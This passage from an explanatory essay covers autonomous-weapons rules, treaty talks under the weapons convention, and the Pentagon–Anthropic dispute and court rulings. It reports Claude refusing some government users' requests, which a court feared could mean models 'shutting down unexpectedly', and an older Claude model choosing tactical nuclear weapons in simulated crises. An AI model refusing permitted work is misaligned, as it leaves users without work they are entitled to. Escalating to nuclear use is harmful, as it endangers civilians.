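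An update could also improve the rules by addressing software that plans and carries out several steps of an attack, as Just Security recommends. Rules about individual weapons don't clearly cover such software. A Senate panel has approved its own rules for AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

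### The Red Cross's proposal

The ICRC wants binding limits that a commander's judgment cannot override. Since 2021 it has asked states to adopt two bans and a set of restrictions:

- States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- They would ban autonomous weapons that target people.
- Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Armies would have to limit how long the weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, and keep them away from civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

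The two sets of rules give similar answers for some weapons and very different ones for others:

| Weapon | Could an army use it under the US directive? | Could it under the Red Cross's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Yes, without the senior review | Yes |
| The officer's drone in empty desert, with a working radio link | Yes, after the senior review | Yes, within limits of time and area |
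| The same drone on a road full of refugees | Perhaps, if the commander judges the attack lawful | No |
| A drone that hunts armed people | Yes, after the senior review | No |
| A drone that keeps changing how it selects targets | Only after new tests of each change | No, if users cannot predict the effects |

The biggest difference concerns weapons that target people. The ICRC's reasons for a ban include dignity and the danger of misidentifying civilians and surrendered soldiers. If Arkin is right that machines could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a permanent ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But no army has yet published error rates showing that such a machine exists, so nobody can show that a ban would have this effect.

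The restrictions on attacking objects also have a drawback. Fighters often travel in ordinary pickup trucks, which are military because of how they are used, not by nature. An autonomous weapon would not be allowed to attack them, even where a pilot lawfully could. An enemy could exploit this by avoiding military vehicles, and the army would then need a person to select those targets. That seems acceptable in a town, where the same kind of truck may be carrying a family, but it is harder to accept for an army that has lost its radio links and is facing an invasion.

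### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted an agreement in 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol, which would add new rules to the convention by 2028.

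Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes in the text. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for stronger international law, and he plainly favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative in its own right:

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
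| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed in the last hour and a half. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

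A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution setting up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention five years later. But the committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while an "instrument" on autonomous weapons could turn out to be a list of voluntary principles. Dropping "protocol" therefore probably matters more than dropping "negotiate". Without "prohibitions and restrictions", the text might also only repeat existing law.

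Government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide whether to make it binding only after the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who co-wrote *Crimes of Dispassion*, called it a "damp squib".

Supporters of a treaty argue that the people who wrote the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to the technology. Some supporters also think time is short, because limits will be harder to agree on once many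 armies rely on the weapons.

Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Both countries are developing such weapons and, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, want fewer restrictions on doing so. Their stake in these weapons is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but it doesn't refute them.

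Russia is right that the existing law applies. An army that sends a drone against civilians breaks that law, with or without a new treaty. But the law contains no specific limit on how many hours a weapon may search, and no explicit rule on whether somebody must always be able to call it off. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether the officer's drone is legal, and a treaty could settle the question before anyone launched it.

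The best argument for voluntary norms is that the countries with the most advanced weapons might accept them sooner than binding rules, and could revise them as the technology changes. But a government can abandon a voluntary norm when it becomes inconvenient, which is likely to be during a war.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after the convention's members failed to agree on a ban. The resulting Mine Ban Treaty binds most countries, but not Russia or the United States. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict, but would probably not bind the main developers at first. Talks under the convention include those developers, but each can weaken the rules because decisions require consensus.

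### An unwritten understanding between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control".

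Even if both leaders accept Bessent's description, it may require little. The officer who launches the drone is involved in a military decision, and so is an analyst who spends 20 seconds approving a name. The understanding could therefore permit everything Directive 3000.09 permits. For comparison, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment. That agreement also covered only one decision, whereas "military decisions" could include anything from choosing a target to ordering fuel.

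The reported understanding still gives some support to the moral argument for human control. Two rival governments with strong reasons to automate their forces apparently both found it hard to defend leaving people out of the decision altogether. But they may have feared losing control of their own weapons as much as they cared about the people those weapons might kill.

### Why Anthropic refused

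The American government and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, disputed who may set limits on military AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

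In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. He also warned that he might use an emergency production law to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

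Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not "second-guessing" the military's expertise. The company's objection to mass surveillance went beyond reliability, because it thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

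Heyns would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never made a mistake, but an objection based on reliability no longer applies once the weapon is reliable enough. To use the reliability objection, someone has to set an acceptable failure rate and test Claude against it. The tests described earlier support some caution. Even the Claude model with the best legal score in WARBENCH missed some legal constraints, and an older Claude model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's simulated crises. But neither test put Claude in control of a drone, and newer models may do better, so these results cannot establish how reliable such a weapon would be.

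Anthropic's restriction was also narrow. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Amnesty International says that this American strike killed 156 people, including 120 children. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover software that helps choose targets if a person approves each one, however quickly. Anthropic's restriction therefore did not address automation bias.

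### Who should decide what is acceptable?

The government's main argument was that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the country fights. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that the military needs "full access" to models in its sensitive systems. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

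The democratic concern is serious because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and a different chief executive might use the same power to obstruct a justified defence. Soldiers also need to know before an operation whether their software will work. But declining to sell something is usually not a veto. Hegseth said at the February meeting that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them.

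A limit to "lawful" uses is also weak in this case. No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons other than mines, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A right to every lawful use therefore lets the department that wants the weapon set most of the limits on it. General law still forbids attacks on civilians, but Anthropic was worried about mistakes by Claude rather than criminal orders from commanders.

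### What the courts decided

The government did more than end its contract with Anthropic. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to cases in two courts.

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. She also found that the designation before her court violated the law it relied on. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not hold that it must accept Anthropic's terms.

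The other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On 25 September they upheld it by 2 votes to 1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

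The majority worried that Claude's restrictions could make a military operation fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The judges noted that Claude had more than once declined requests from government users. Lin had found that Anthropic could not enforce its military terms through the software or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. She also found that a known case of refusals, at a public health agency, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

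These findings are compatible, because a company may be unable to switch a model off even though it trained the model in a way that leads to refusals. If the Pentagon can't predict when Claude will refuse, that supports the government's wish for a different supplier, since a refusal at the wrong moment could endanger soldiers whatever caused it. The same uncertainty would also be a reason not to let Claude select and attack targets alone, which supports Anthropic's warning about reliability.

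On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case decided in September, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

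Lin ruled on how the government may treat a critic, and the appeals court ruled on when the Pentagon may exclude a supplier. Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are morally acceptable. A person could agree with Anthropic about the weapons and still think the Pentagon was entitled to replace it, or approve of autonomous weapons and still think the government punished the company illegally.

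### Other companies

One company's refusal has limited effect if its competitors accept the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI made a new agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI did not obtain the constraints Anthropic had sought, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. This principle requires less than meaningful human control, because a commander can be responsible for launching a weapon that nobody can stop.

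Company policies can also change quickly. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in 2024. Such promises are a poor substitute for law because a company can withdraw them when its competitors win contracts or a government threatens it. They can still delay the use of an unreliable system, and they record the opinion of the engineers who know the system best.

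The June 2026 memorandum makes it harder for companies to act on that knowledge later. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, once the military has deployed a model, the company may not withdraw it from military use on its own initiative, even over safety concerns. Soldiers need protection against losing software mid-operation. But suppose a company discovers that its model, running on thousands of drones, mistakes ambulances for troop carriers at night. A safer rule would require the company to report the fault immediately and the military to stop using the model for that task until someone had corrected the fault.
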